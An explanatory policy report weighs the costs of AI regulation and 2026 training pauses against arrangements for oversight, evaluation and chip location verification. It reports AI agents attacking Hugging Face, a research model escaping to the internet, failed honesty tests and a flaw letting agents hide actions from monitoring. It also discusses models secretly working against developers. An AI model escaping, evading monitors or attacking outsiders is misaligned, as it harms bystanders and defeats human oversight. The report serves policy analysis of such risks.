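The most quoted figures on the cost of AI regulation are forecasts about the EU's AI Act, not numbers from the accounts of companies that have complied with it. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025) cites estimates that compliance could cost up to €400,000 for some systems, or add as much as 17 per cent to development costs. *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* (2026) repeats the €400,000 figure.

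The Center for Data Innovation, which published the €400,000 figure in 2021, is affiliated with ITIF, which receives funding from technology companies. The 17 per cent figure came from a study for the European Commission, and the study's researchers later stressed that it assumed a company that was not already doing any of the required work. Both estimates concern systems that the law treats as high-risk because of how people use them, such as software that sorts job applications, rather than frontier models.

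They still show how differently fixed and proportional costs fall on developers. The table takes the training costs of OpenAI's GPT models from Belfield's appendix to *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* and, for simplicity, treats one euro as one dollar.

| Training run | Estimated cost | A fixed $400,000 as a share of it | A charge of 17 per cent |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | $50,000 | 800% | $8,500 |
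| GPT-3 | $2.1 million | 19% | $357,000 |
| GPT-4 | $41 million | 1% | $7 million |
| A run of 10²⁶ FLOP | $100 million | 0.4% | $17 million |

A fixed cost that applied to everyone would make a project like GPT-2 nine times as expensive but barely change the cost of a 10²⁶ FLOP training run. A proportional cost would add little to the budgets of small projects and the most to those of the leading developers. Critics who fear that regulation would protect large companies therefore have a strong case against requirements that impose a fixed cost on every developer, but a much weaker one against requirements that start at 10²⁶ FLOP.

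The gap between training costs and compliance costs is widening. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) reports that the cost of a frontier model's final training run has grown about 3.5 times a year since 2020 and, on that trend, will pass $1 billion by 2027. Even if compliance for such a model cost $20 million, fifty times the European estimate, it would add only 2 per cent to the cost of that run.

OpenAI has published a rare estimate of a proportional cost. It already used software to monitor some of its models' work, and after the attack on Hugging Face it extended this monitoring to all reinforcement learning and testing in which its more capable models use tools. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) puts the extra computing at roughly 20 per cent of the inference compute being monitored. If a company spent $10 billion a year on inference and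 had to monitor half of it, monitoring would cost $1 billion a year, far more than any estimate of the cost of paperwork. The percentage is OpenAI's own figure and varies a lot between tasks. OpenAI also chose this system itself, and a regulator might accept something cheaper or demand something stricter.

*Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* argues that AI systems are becoming too large and changing too quickly for experts to check by hand, so software will have to do it. This software would be expensive to write but cheap to run, which would favour large developers unless governments or nonprofits gave it away.

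Low spending on compliance isn't always good news either, because it can mean that companies have largely evaded a rule. *Red Teaming AI Policy* points out that high compliance costs, combined with fines of up to €35 million or 7 per cent of global revenue, give companies a reason to obey the letter of the European law while avoiding as much of its substance as they can.

### Products that reached Europe late

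Critics of European regulation often point to products that reach Europe months after their American release. Apple launched Apple Intelligence, a set of AI features, in the United States in October 2024 and brought it to iPhones in the EU the following April. Apple blamed the delay on the Digital Markets Act, a competition law that requires large companies to open parts of their systems to rivals.

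Europeans could use the same features on Mac computers from October, because the competition law covered the iPhone's software but not the Mac's. AI safety rules therefore probably did not cause the delay. Apple was also fighting the competition law at the time, so it had a reason to make the law's drawbacks visible to customers. The delay was real, but it is weak evidence of what a testing requirement would do.

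Investment figures are even harder to interpret. European AI companies attracted far less private money than American ones long before the AI Act existed, so the gap cannot measure the law's effect. A better test would compare European start-ups whose products the law covers with similar ones whose products it does not cover.

### The company pauses of 2026

In the second half of 2026, two leading developers slowed down by choice, which gives a small test of what slowing down costs.

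| Company and date of announcement | What stopped | For how long | What came next |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | Reinforcement learning on the latest models meant for release | Two weeks, and longer for the largest planned run | GPT-6 Astra, in September |
| OpenAI, September | Reinforcement learning and internal use of frontier models | 11 days | GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November |
| Anthropic, November | Pre-training of its next model | At least six weeks, until January | Not yet known |

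OpenAI first paused reinforcement learning, the part of post-training that rewards a model for good results, to strengthen its research computers after the Hugging Face attack. The company reported "great cost and delays to frontier research" but gave no figure. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) noted that smaller training runs and work on customer products continued. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reported that a significant number of jobs involving Astra were still waiting for safer computers when the company announced the pause.

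OpenAI paused training in September after a research model used a configuration error to reach the internet. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reported that the company set teams of AI agents to look for other ways out, fixed what they found, and resumed training on 1 October. The pause hardly interrupted sales, as OpenAI's list of releases shows GPT-6 Sol and Luna on 22 September and GPT-6.1 Sol on 29 September.

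OpenAI's customers lost one product, GPT-6.1 Astra. Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI cancels October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after failed safety tests*, reported that some of the failed tests measured honesty. The replacement arrived nearly two months after the cancellation, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). Customers therefore waited several weeks longer for a better top model, though they could use the cheaper GPT-6.1 Sol in the meantime.

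OpenAI also lost ground to its rivals. Mynavi News' *OpenAI、GPT-6.2の第1弾「Astra」「Sol」を発表* (2026) reports that Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had overtaken GPT-6 Astra on a general index from the company Artificial Analysis, and that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had beaten it on some programming tests. The new Astra scored 62 on the index, ahead of Google's 60 but behind Anthropic's 65. Leading companies often overtake one another, so the pauses may not have caused OpenAI to fall behind.

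Anthropic's delay is the longest of the three, and no particular incident prompted it. WPXI reported that Amodei called six weeks "substantial" because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones. If the nearest rival were three months behind, a six-week delay would use up almost half of the lead. A few weeks earlier, METR had reviewed the company's internal data and estimated that Anthropic was improving its models at certain tasks about twice as fast as a year before. At that rate, a six-week delay would lose about as much progress on those tasks as a twelve-week delay would have in 2025.

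Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that Anthropic's shares jumped on the news, and they closed 15.9 per cent higher. But the company had been on the stock market for less than two weeks, and one day's trading cannot show whether investors were reacting to the delay or to something else in Amodei's essay.

### Why a lone pause says little about a treaty

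When OpenAI announced its first pause, its competitors kept going (PYMNTS, *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas*). A company that slows down alone can lose customers and researchers to its rivals. A treaty that bound all of them would largely prevent those losses, so one company's experience exaggerates the harm each would suffer under a treaty.

The public could lose much more from a general halt than from any pause so far, even if each company found the halt easier to bear. When OpenAI cancelled its model, disappointed customers could turn to Google or Anthropic, which were still improving theirs. Under a treaty that halted every company, nobody would have released anything better.

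Companies also choose pauses that suit them. OpenAI decided which work to exempt and when to resume, and its engineers spent the time on repairs the company needed anyway. Under a treaty, other governments would share the decision to resume, and inspectors would need access that no company had to grant in 2026. Short pauses also waste less money on idle chips. If 100,000 chips cost $4 billion and last four years, a two-week pause that leaves them idle wastes about $38 million. A two-year pause wastes $2 billion, unless the owner can use the chips to serve customers.

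The academic studies have a similar limitation, since each concerns the law of one country or region. A developer who disliked GDPR could stop offering an app in Europe and sell it elsewhere, and French customers could buy foreign products if French firms stopped improving theirs. International rules would remove some of these alternatives. They could also save money if one shared assessment replaced many national ones. None of the studies measured a ban on a whole class of research or the cost of admitting foreign inspectors. It would be a mistake, for instance, to apply the 5.4 per cent from France to a treaty covering a dozen very large companies.

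### Delayed benefits and avoided accidents

Even an accurate figure for lost innovation would be only half of the calculation, because some delays prevent accidents. Let *B* be the extra benefit that a new model would bring each year, *t* the length of the delay in years, *L* the loss from a serious accident, and *d* the amount by which the delay lowers the chance of one. The delay is worthwhile if

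*d* × *L* > *B* × *t*.

Suppose the new model would be worth an extra $10 billion a year and an accident would cost $200 billion, which is in the range Amodei fears from a large attack by AI agents. A six-week delay gives up about $1.2 billion of benefits, so to be worthwhile it needs to lower the chance of an accident by only 0.6 percentage points. A year's delay would have to lower it by 5 points. If the model were worth $100 billion a year, for example because it sped up medical research, a year's delay would have to lower the chance by 50 points, which is hardly believable for a single model. The figures are invented, but they show why a person can reasonably support Anthropic's six weeks and oppose a halt of several years. If nobody improves safety during a delay, *d* is zero and the delay gives up benefits without making an accident less likely.

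Delays and accidents harm different people. When a model is late, its developer loses revenue and its customers lose whatever the model would have done for them. Many victims of an accident would be bystanders, as Hugging Face was. OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

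Outsiders can gain from a pause in the same way. While testing its defences in September, OpenAI found a dangerous flaw in Brotli, a data compression tool that much web software uses. Brotli's programmers had fixed the underlying fault in February without realising it was a security problem, but they released a new version only after OpenAI reported it. An earlier review by METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, found a weakness that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from OpenAI's monitoring. OpenAI says it has since repaired the flaws affecting its production safeguards, although the reviewers had not checked the repairs.

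A developer weighing its own profits would count little of the harm to outsiders, so it would probably spend less time on safety than the public would want. But it would also count little of the loss to patients waiting for a treatment that a delayed model might have found.

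## How existing arrangements balance cooperation, privacy and innovation

Several existing arrangements are meant to protect outsiders from AI accidents without exposing too many secrets or slowing too much useful work. For each one, the designers have had to decide what governments or companies share, who sees it, what stays exempt, and what happens if somebody breaks the rules.

| Arrangement | What is shared | Who sees it | What is exempt | What happens on breach |
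|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act (general-purpose models) | Technical documents, test results, serious incidents | The European Commission | Military uses, pure research, most work before release | Fines, or withdrawal of the model |
| Council of Europe convention | Reports on how each state applies it | Other members | Defence, national security, most research | Talks between states |
| Network of AI safety institutes | Test methods, joint results | Member institutes and the public | Whatever a member or company withholds | Nothing |
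| UN scientific panel and Global Dialogue | Research and opinions | Everyone | Military AI | Nothing, as there are no rules to break |
| US–China dialogue and incident channel | Testing practices, warnings | The two governments | Not defined | No announced penalty |
| White House accord and embedded evaluators | Internal models, data and records | Evaluators the company chooses | Set by each contract | Evaluators can say so publicly |
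| Chip Security Act (not yet law) | Where exported chips are | Chip makers and the US government | What the chips compute | Reports to the Commerce Department, which enforces export law |

Only the European law combines a right to see private information with a heavy penalty.

### The European Union's AI Act

The AI Act's rules for general-purpose models apply to any company that offers one in the EU, including American and Chinese companies. A developer must tell the European Commission within two weeks of learning that training a model has taken, or will take, more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The law then presumes that the model poses a "systemic risk", though the developer may argue otherwise. The developer has to test the model, reduce the risks it finds, protect the weights and report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office. The Commission can change the threshold without a new law, which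 partly addresses the complaint that fixed numbers go out of date.

The Commission has had the power to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can first request documents. If they aren't enough, officials or independent experts can test the model, with access to its source code if necessary. The Commission can then require the developer to fix a problem, restrict the model or withdraw it from the European market. Fines can reach 3 per cent of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a company with revenue of €50 billion could be fined up to €1.5 billion.

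Article 78 of the EU AI Act protects trade secrets. Officials may request only the information they strictly need, must keep it secure, and must delete it once they no longer need it. They can still see the secrets, which a secure enclave would prevent, so a developer has to trust the Commission's computers and staff. That is reasonable for a company that wants to sell in Europe, but a rival state would find it much harder to accept.

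The law exempts models used only for scientific research, and generally any research, testing or development before a model goes on the market. This spares universities and lets companies experiment without asking permission. It also leaves a gap, because the agents that attacked Hugging Face were taking part in a test. Under Commission guidance, the duties cover a model's whole life, beginning with its training, but a model that a company uses only internally may not be covered.

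OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed a voluntary code of practice that Meta refused to sign. It gives developers five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach after they learn that their model was involved, so the deadline's usefulness depends on the developer's own monitoring. Hugging Face told the public that it had been attacked before OpenAI traced the attack to its own agents, so the five days would have started only after the attack was public.

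The EU has also delayed the law's duties on high-risk systems, to which the €400,000 compliance estimate applied. An amending act called the Digital Omnibus entered into force in July 2026 and moved these duties to December 2027 and August 2028, according to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The date for the rules on general-purpose models did not change. The EU thus gave many ordinary businesses more time than it gave a few very large developers, which fits the evidence on who can best afford a fixed cost.

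### The Council of Europe's convention

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 countries that is separate from the EU, opened the first binding treaty on AI for signature in September 2024. Signatories include the EU, Britain, Canada, Japan and, under Biden, the United States. The treaty requires public bodies to use AI in ways that respect human rights, democracy and the rule of law. For private companies, each government can either apply the treaty's duties or take "other appropriate measures".

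A government need not apply the treaty to activities that protect its national security, although those activities must still respect international human rights law. The treaty does not cover national defence. It also does not cover research on systems that nobody yet uses, unless testing them could interfere with people's rights.

These exemptions mean that no government has to show another its military or intelligence work, and several would probably have refused to sign without them. But they weaken the treaty's protection of human rights, because intelligence agencies are among the bodies most able to watch people with AI. Members report to one another at a conference that can make recommendations but cannot inspect or fine anyone. If an intelligence agency used AI to search someone's phone records, that person would do better to rely on older law, such as the European Convention on Human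 Rights, which has a court.

### Joint tests by government institutes

Nine countries and the EU formed a network of AI safety institutes in November 2024. The members include the United States, Britain, Japan, Singapore and Kenya, but not China. In the first joint exercise, several institutes ran the same tests on Meta's Llama 3.1 and found that small differences in method could change the scores. A later exercise tested two models in ten languages and found that their safeguards were generally somewhat weaker outside English. Anyone could download the models used in both exercises, so no company had to reveal secrets.

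Tests of unreleased models take place outside the network. Accascina (2026), in *UN Approaching AI From Wrong Side*, points out that Britain's AI Security Institute and the American Center for AI Standards and Innovation test frontier models under voluntary agreements with the developers, and asks why the other 191 states should not have the same assurance. One reason is that a report on how to defeat a model's safeguards would help attackers if it leaked, and sending it to 193 governments would make a leak very likely. A plain summary of the result would be safer to share, but its readers would have to trust the British and American testers.

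In December 2025 the International Network of AI Safety Institutes dropped "safety" from its name and became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Britain and the United States had already renamed their own institutes. The change suits an American government that dislikes talk of AI safety, and it may have helped keep the United States in the network. The new name is also accurate, because members compare methods and have never had power over developers.

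*International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) proposes a treaty under which a network of institutes would oversee audits of models above a compute threshold, and could pause development if the risks were unacceptable. Developers now admit government testers voluntarily, perhaps partly because the testers cannot stop them. Under the treaty, developers would have more to lose from a bad result, so the network would also need a legal right of entry.

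### The United Nations panel and dialogue

The UN General Assembly created a scientific panel of 40 experts and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a regular meeting open to every member state, in August 2025. The Assembly appointed the panel's members in February 2026 over American objections. Both bodies deal only with civilian AI. The panel summarises research without recommending particular policies, and it released its first assessment in Geneva in July 2026.

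Neither body can demand a company's data or a state's secrets, so they do not threaten anyone's privacy and cannot delay a product. Accascina complains that the UN therefore deals with AI only after companies have made it. No UN body has technical staff who can examine a laboratory's work, and countries have no shared system for reporting incidents. Accascina describes the limits fairly, but a panel without such powers may be all that most members would currently accept. Governments with few experts of their own can still use the panel's assessment to question what companies and larger states tell them.

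Many governments want more international oversight of AI. Regroup Playbook's *Look to the Skies* reports that almost two-thirds of the leaders who spoke at the General Assembly in September mentioned AI. Türkiye proposed a UN convention, and Germany and Singapore proposed mandatory testing and incident reporting. More than 30 countries now support the leaders' call for control of frontier models. None of these proposals has yet given the UN any inspection rights.

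### The incident channel and the Shenzhen understanding

After Xi visited Washington in September 2026, the White House announced a regular dialogue with China on the risks and benefits of AI, and a channel for communicating about incidents. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) noted that the White House fact sheet did not define an incident. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that nobody had explained what each side would tell the other.

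A more precise agreement dates from 1971, when the United States and the Soviet Union promised to notify each other immediately of any accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident that might detonate a nuclear weapon and risk starting a war. An AI version might require a warning whenever a developer learned that its agents had entered computers in the other country without permission. If American AI agents escaped from a test and broke into a Chinese bank's computers, a prompt call could persuade Beijing that it was an accident and not an attack by the US government. Washington could make that call only if the developer had noticed the escape and reported it.

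The warning would also reveal that an American model could break into the bank, and perhaps how. Both governments may have left the terms vague to keep control over such disclosures. Vague terms avoid intrusion, but they mean neither side can treat the other's silence as evidence that nothing has happened.

On 10 November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the US-China AI dialogue to include an exchange of good practices for testing advanced models before release and keeping them under human control, according to HeadTopics' *Scott Bessent Previews US-China AI Dialogue Ahead of Shenzhen Talks* (2026). Governments could share such methods without revealing the results for any particular model.

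The Shenzhen meeting added the unwritten understanding on military decisions that Bessent reported, though his wording leaves its scope unclear. He said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" AI makes, but also that AI should not act alone in "major military actions". Only the first phrase would clearly cover a drone choosing a single target. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes the Chinese news agency Xinhua's account, in which Xi spoke more generally of ensuring that AI "remains under human control".

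Human involvement could mean approving each target, launching and supervising a swarm of drones, or writing the swarm's orders a day earlier. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that without clear limits, commanders under pressure could come to rely on the machine's recommendations. Both armed forces could therefore formally comply with the understanding while giving software more and more of the work. Frudd (2026) reported in *Bessent* that in September the Pentagon had announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command, and nothing in Bessent's account rules out such a command.

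Nobody could easily check compliance either. Satellites can detect a missile strike but can't show whether an officer approved it, and the records that would show this are among a state's most closely guarded secrets. The understanding may still help if it gives officers on both sides a reason to object when someone proposes removing people from a decision.

Trump said after the meeting that both leaders wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes" and would work on them together, according to Frudd. He also ruled out regulation that would destroy "trillions of dollars of value". These remarks leave more room for an agreement than his September speech did, but they have not yet led to a shared rule.

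### Evaluators inside the companies

On 29 September 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a voluntary accord at the White House. It encourages each company to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator", according to *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), a CNBC report carried by Formosa Deportiva. The accord does not settle who pays the evaluators or what they see, so each company has written its own terms.

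Anthropic has gone furthest. In October it gave six METR researchers laptops, office space and roughly the same access to internal tools as its own risk assessment teams, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access*. METR can publish its findings without the company's approval. Anthropic may ask it to remove customer data, legally privileged information and details of how its models are built, but METR can tell readers what kind of information it removed and whether it agreed. Evaluators on the lowest of Anthropic's three levels of access, such as the biosafety group SecureBio, do narrower reviews and need permission to publish.

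OpenAI signed contracts with four evaluators on 16 November: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo plans to have six people work inside the company for four months and publish two reports. It will examine four claims:

- training did not reward models for secretly working against their developers;
- demanding tests do not bring out such behaviour;
- models have not attempted it during internal use;
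- monitoring would detect the reasoning behind it.

OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including the evidence for a conclusion, but it cannot request removals just because a finding is unfavourable. The rule on interviews is stricter. If an employee tells Apollo that a model tried to switch off its monitoring, for example, Apollo can publish this only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it by other means. If OpenAI refuses, Apollo can say so and explain how this limits its conclusions. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praises the choice of evaluators but argues that these terms fall short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September.

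Work has begun at Anthropic, and OpenAI has moved from a promise to signed contracts. It is less certain whether the evaluators are independent enough. Anthropic first named the consultancy Accenture as an embedded evaluator and is paying for its work. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* noted that the two companies already ran a joint business group. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that nobody who has other significant business with a developer should serve as its embedded evaluator.

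Evaluators who depend on interviews also need employees to feel able to talk, because frightened staff will tell them less. In early October OpenAI dismissed three people, saying they had broken its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believe they lost their jobs because of how they had communicated with outside evaluators, and one said that former colleagues were now afraid to speak. OpenAI disputes this.

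Anthropic's comparison with bank supervisors is imperfect, because supervisors work for a government that can order a bank to change, while METR can only publish a criticism or leave. Under the arrangement, a company exposes its secrets to a few people it has chosen and doesn't have to show them to officials or rivals. A foreign government gets little beyond the published reports. China is unlikely to rely on six Americans' account of an American company, and Anthropic probably wouldn't give a Chinese team the same laptops.

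### How a chip can prove where it is

Chip location checks answer a much smaller question, and physics helps to answer it. No signal can travel faster than light, so a quick reply proves that the sender is nearby. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes a method that uses trusted "landmark" servers at known places:

1. The server sends the chip a message, which should contain a fresh random number so that nobody can prepare the reply in advance.
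2. The chip signs the message with a secret key stored inside it and sends it back.
3. The server checks the signature and measures how long the reply took.

Light travels through optical fibre at about 200,000 km per second, or 200 km per millisecond (ms). If the round trip takes *t* milliseconds, the signal has covered at most 200*t* km there and back, so the distance *d* to the chip satisfies

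*d* ≤ 200*t* / 2 = 100*t* km.

A reply within 1 ms means the chip is at most about 100 km away. Radio signals travel through air 50% faster than signals in optical fibre, so a cautious inspector who suspected a special radio link would allow 150 km.

Suppose an exporter sells chips to a data centre near Kuala Lumpur, about 300 km from a landmark server in Singapore. If the server sends a chip a message, the reply will take at least 3 ms to come back. Cables rarely run straight and equipment adds delay, so it might take 8 ms, which would show that the chip is within 800 km of the server. A reply from Shenzhen, about 2,600 km from Singapore, would take at least 26 ms, so the chip cannot be there.

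A smuggler can make a chip look farther away by delaying its reply, but cannot make it look closer. Placing another computer near the server would not help, because that computer lacks the key and would have to pass the message to the real chip and wait for its reply. The method fails if somebody copies the key from the chip. It is also less useful near a border. For example, a 4 ms reply to a server in Hanoi puts a chip within 400 km, an area that includes the Chinese city of Nanning.

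A slow reply proves little, since the network may be busy. A chip that doesn't reply might be in China, broken or switched off. Officials would then need another check, such as a visit or a video tour. The check also doesn't show who is using the chip, so a forbidden customer could rent it over the internet without moving it. Rules on identifying cloud customers address that problem.

Transformer reported in 2025 that researchers had demonstrated the method on Nvidia's H100 chips. The server receives no information about the chip's work, which makes this one of the least intrusive checks for companies and individuals. It is more intrusive for states, because a complete record of American chips abroad would show the US government how much computing power each buyer had and where.

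### The Chip Security Act

American lawmakers introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025 to stop chip smuggling. A researcher told Transformer that smuggled shipments range from a handful of chips to 10,000. Often a shell company in a third country buys the chips legally, relabels them, sends them to China and disappears.

A House committee approved a revised version of the bill by 42 votes to none in March 2026. According to ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026), this version did not force companies to add location tracking or remote shutdown, accepted some existing security practices, and let the Commerce Secretary waive parts of the rules. But Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling* reported that a release from another House committee described the same bill as requiring location verification. The difference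 matters to buyers because a company's stock records would reveal much less than a signal from every chip.

A measure in the annual US defence bill would direct the Commerce Department to require "a location tracking or inventory monitoring mechanism" for advanced AI chips sent abroad, Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. The Senate's version of the bill included the measure in November, though the Trump administration had not endorsed it, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). By early December congressional leaders had agreed to keep it in the final bill, according to Eastland. Both houses still had to pass the bill, but Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century.

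Nvidia and other companies in an industry group had objected that tracking was untested and might not be feasible. On 30 November Nvidia announced that it would require specialised AI cloud companies outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence software, which can locate chips for US government audits. That makes it hard to argue that tracking is impossible. Nvidia's warning about kill switches is still valid, but a chip can sign a message without having a kill switch.

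Nvidia's software may collect more data than a location check needs. The company introduced it in 2025 as an option for customers, and advertised it as a way to monitor how heavily chips were working, how much power they drew and where faults occurred. Those readings are useful to a data centre's owner, but an auditor who had them would also know how busy the site was. A law that required only signed location replies would reveal less about the site.

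In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged "backdoor" risks in its H20 chip, and pointed to calls by American lawmakers for tracking features. Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors, and the regulator gave no public evidence of one. China also wants its companies to buy Chinese chips, so it had a commercial reason to raise the concern. Still, a foreign buyer cannot easily confirm that a tracking feature does only what its maker claims. The maker could help by publishing the feature's code and letting buyers record everything the feature sends, but this would not reveal a fault hidden in the chip itself.

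### What the designs leave unseen

These designs collect information about models, institutions or hardware, and none depends on reading ordinary people's conversations with a chatbot. They therefore protect personal privacy well, but they would miss somebody who misused a published model at home.

Existing arrangements protect military secrets most strongly. The European law, the Council of Europe's convention and the UN bodies all leave out military AI, and the one understanding that covers it is unwritten. A government that fears a rival's secret programme therefore gets almost no reassurance from them. Location checks might reveal that smugglers had diverted American chips to such a programme, but not whether the programme was using Chinese chips.

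Company secrets have less protection, at least from the European Commission and the embedded evaluators, who can learn a great deal about a model. Developers accept this because they want to sell in Europe or because they chose the evaluators, but neither reason would lead an American company to admit Chinese inspectors.

War on the Rocks' *Proving the Negative* considers an alternative the two countries might accept, in which they would declare training runs above a certain size and let each other monitor them, without any cap. Each side would get a warning and could keep developing AI. The article argues that any extra assurance may expose something valuable, while limiting the exposure leaves doubt. Better AI worsens this trade-off, because inspectors could use it to infer secrets from harmless-looking records. In 1963 the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year under a full nuclear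 test ban, and the United States wanted seven. Both numbers were political rather than technical judgements about how much doubt to accept.

Martin and Kelly (2026) are more hopeful. In *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, an article in the online law journal Just Security, they argue that rules can constrain how companies develop and release frontier AI in ways that others can verify, report and independently audit. Existing practice supports parts of that claim. Developers report to the Commission, METR has begun to audit Anthropic, and a signed reply can verify where a chip is. But these checks apply to different companies and fall under different authorities, and American and Chinese officials have not yet agreed to let each other carry out any of them.
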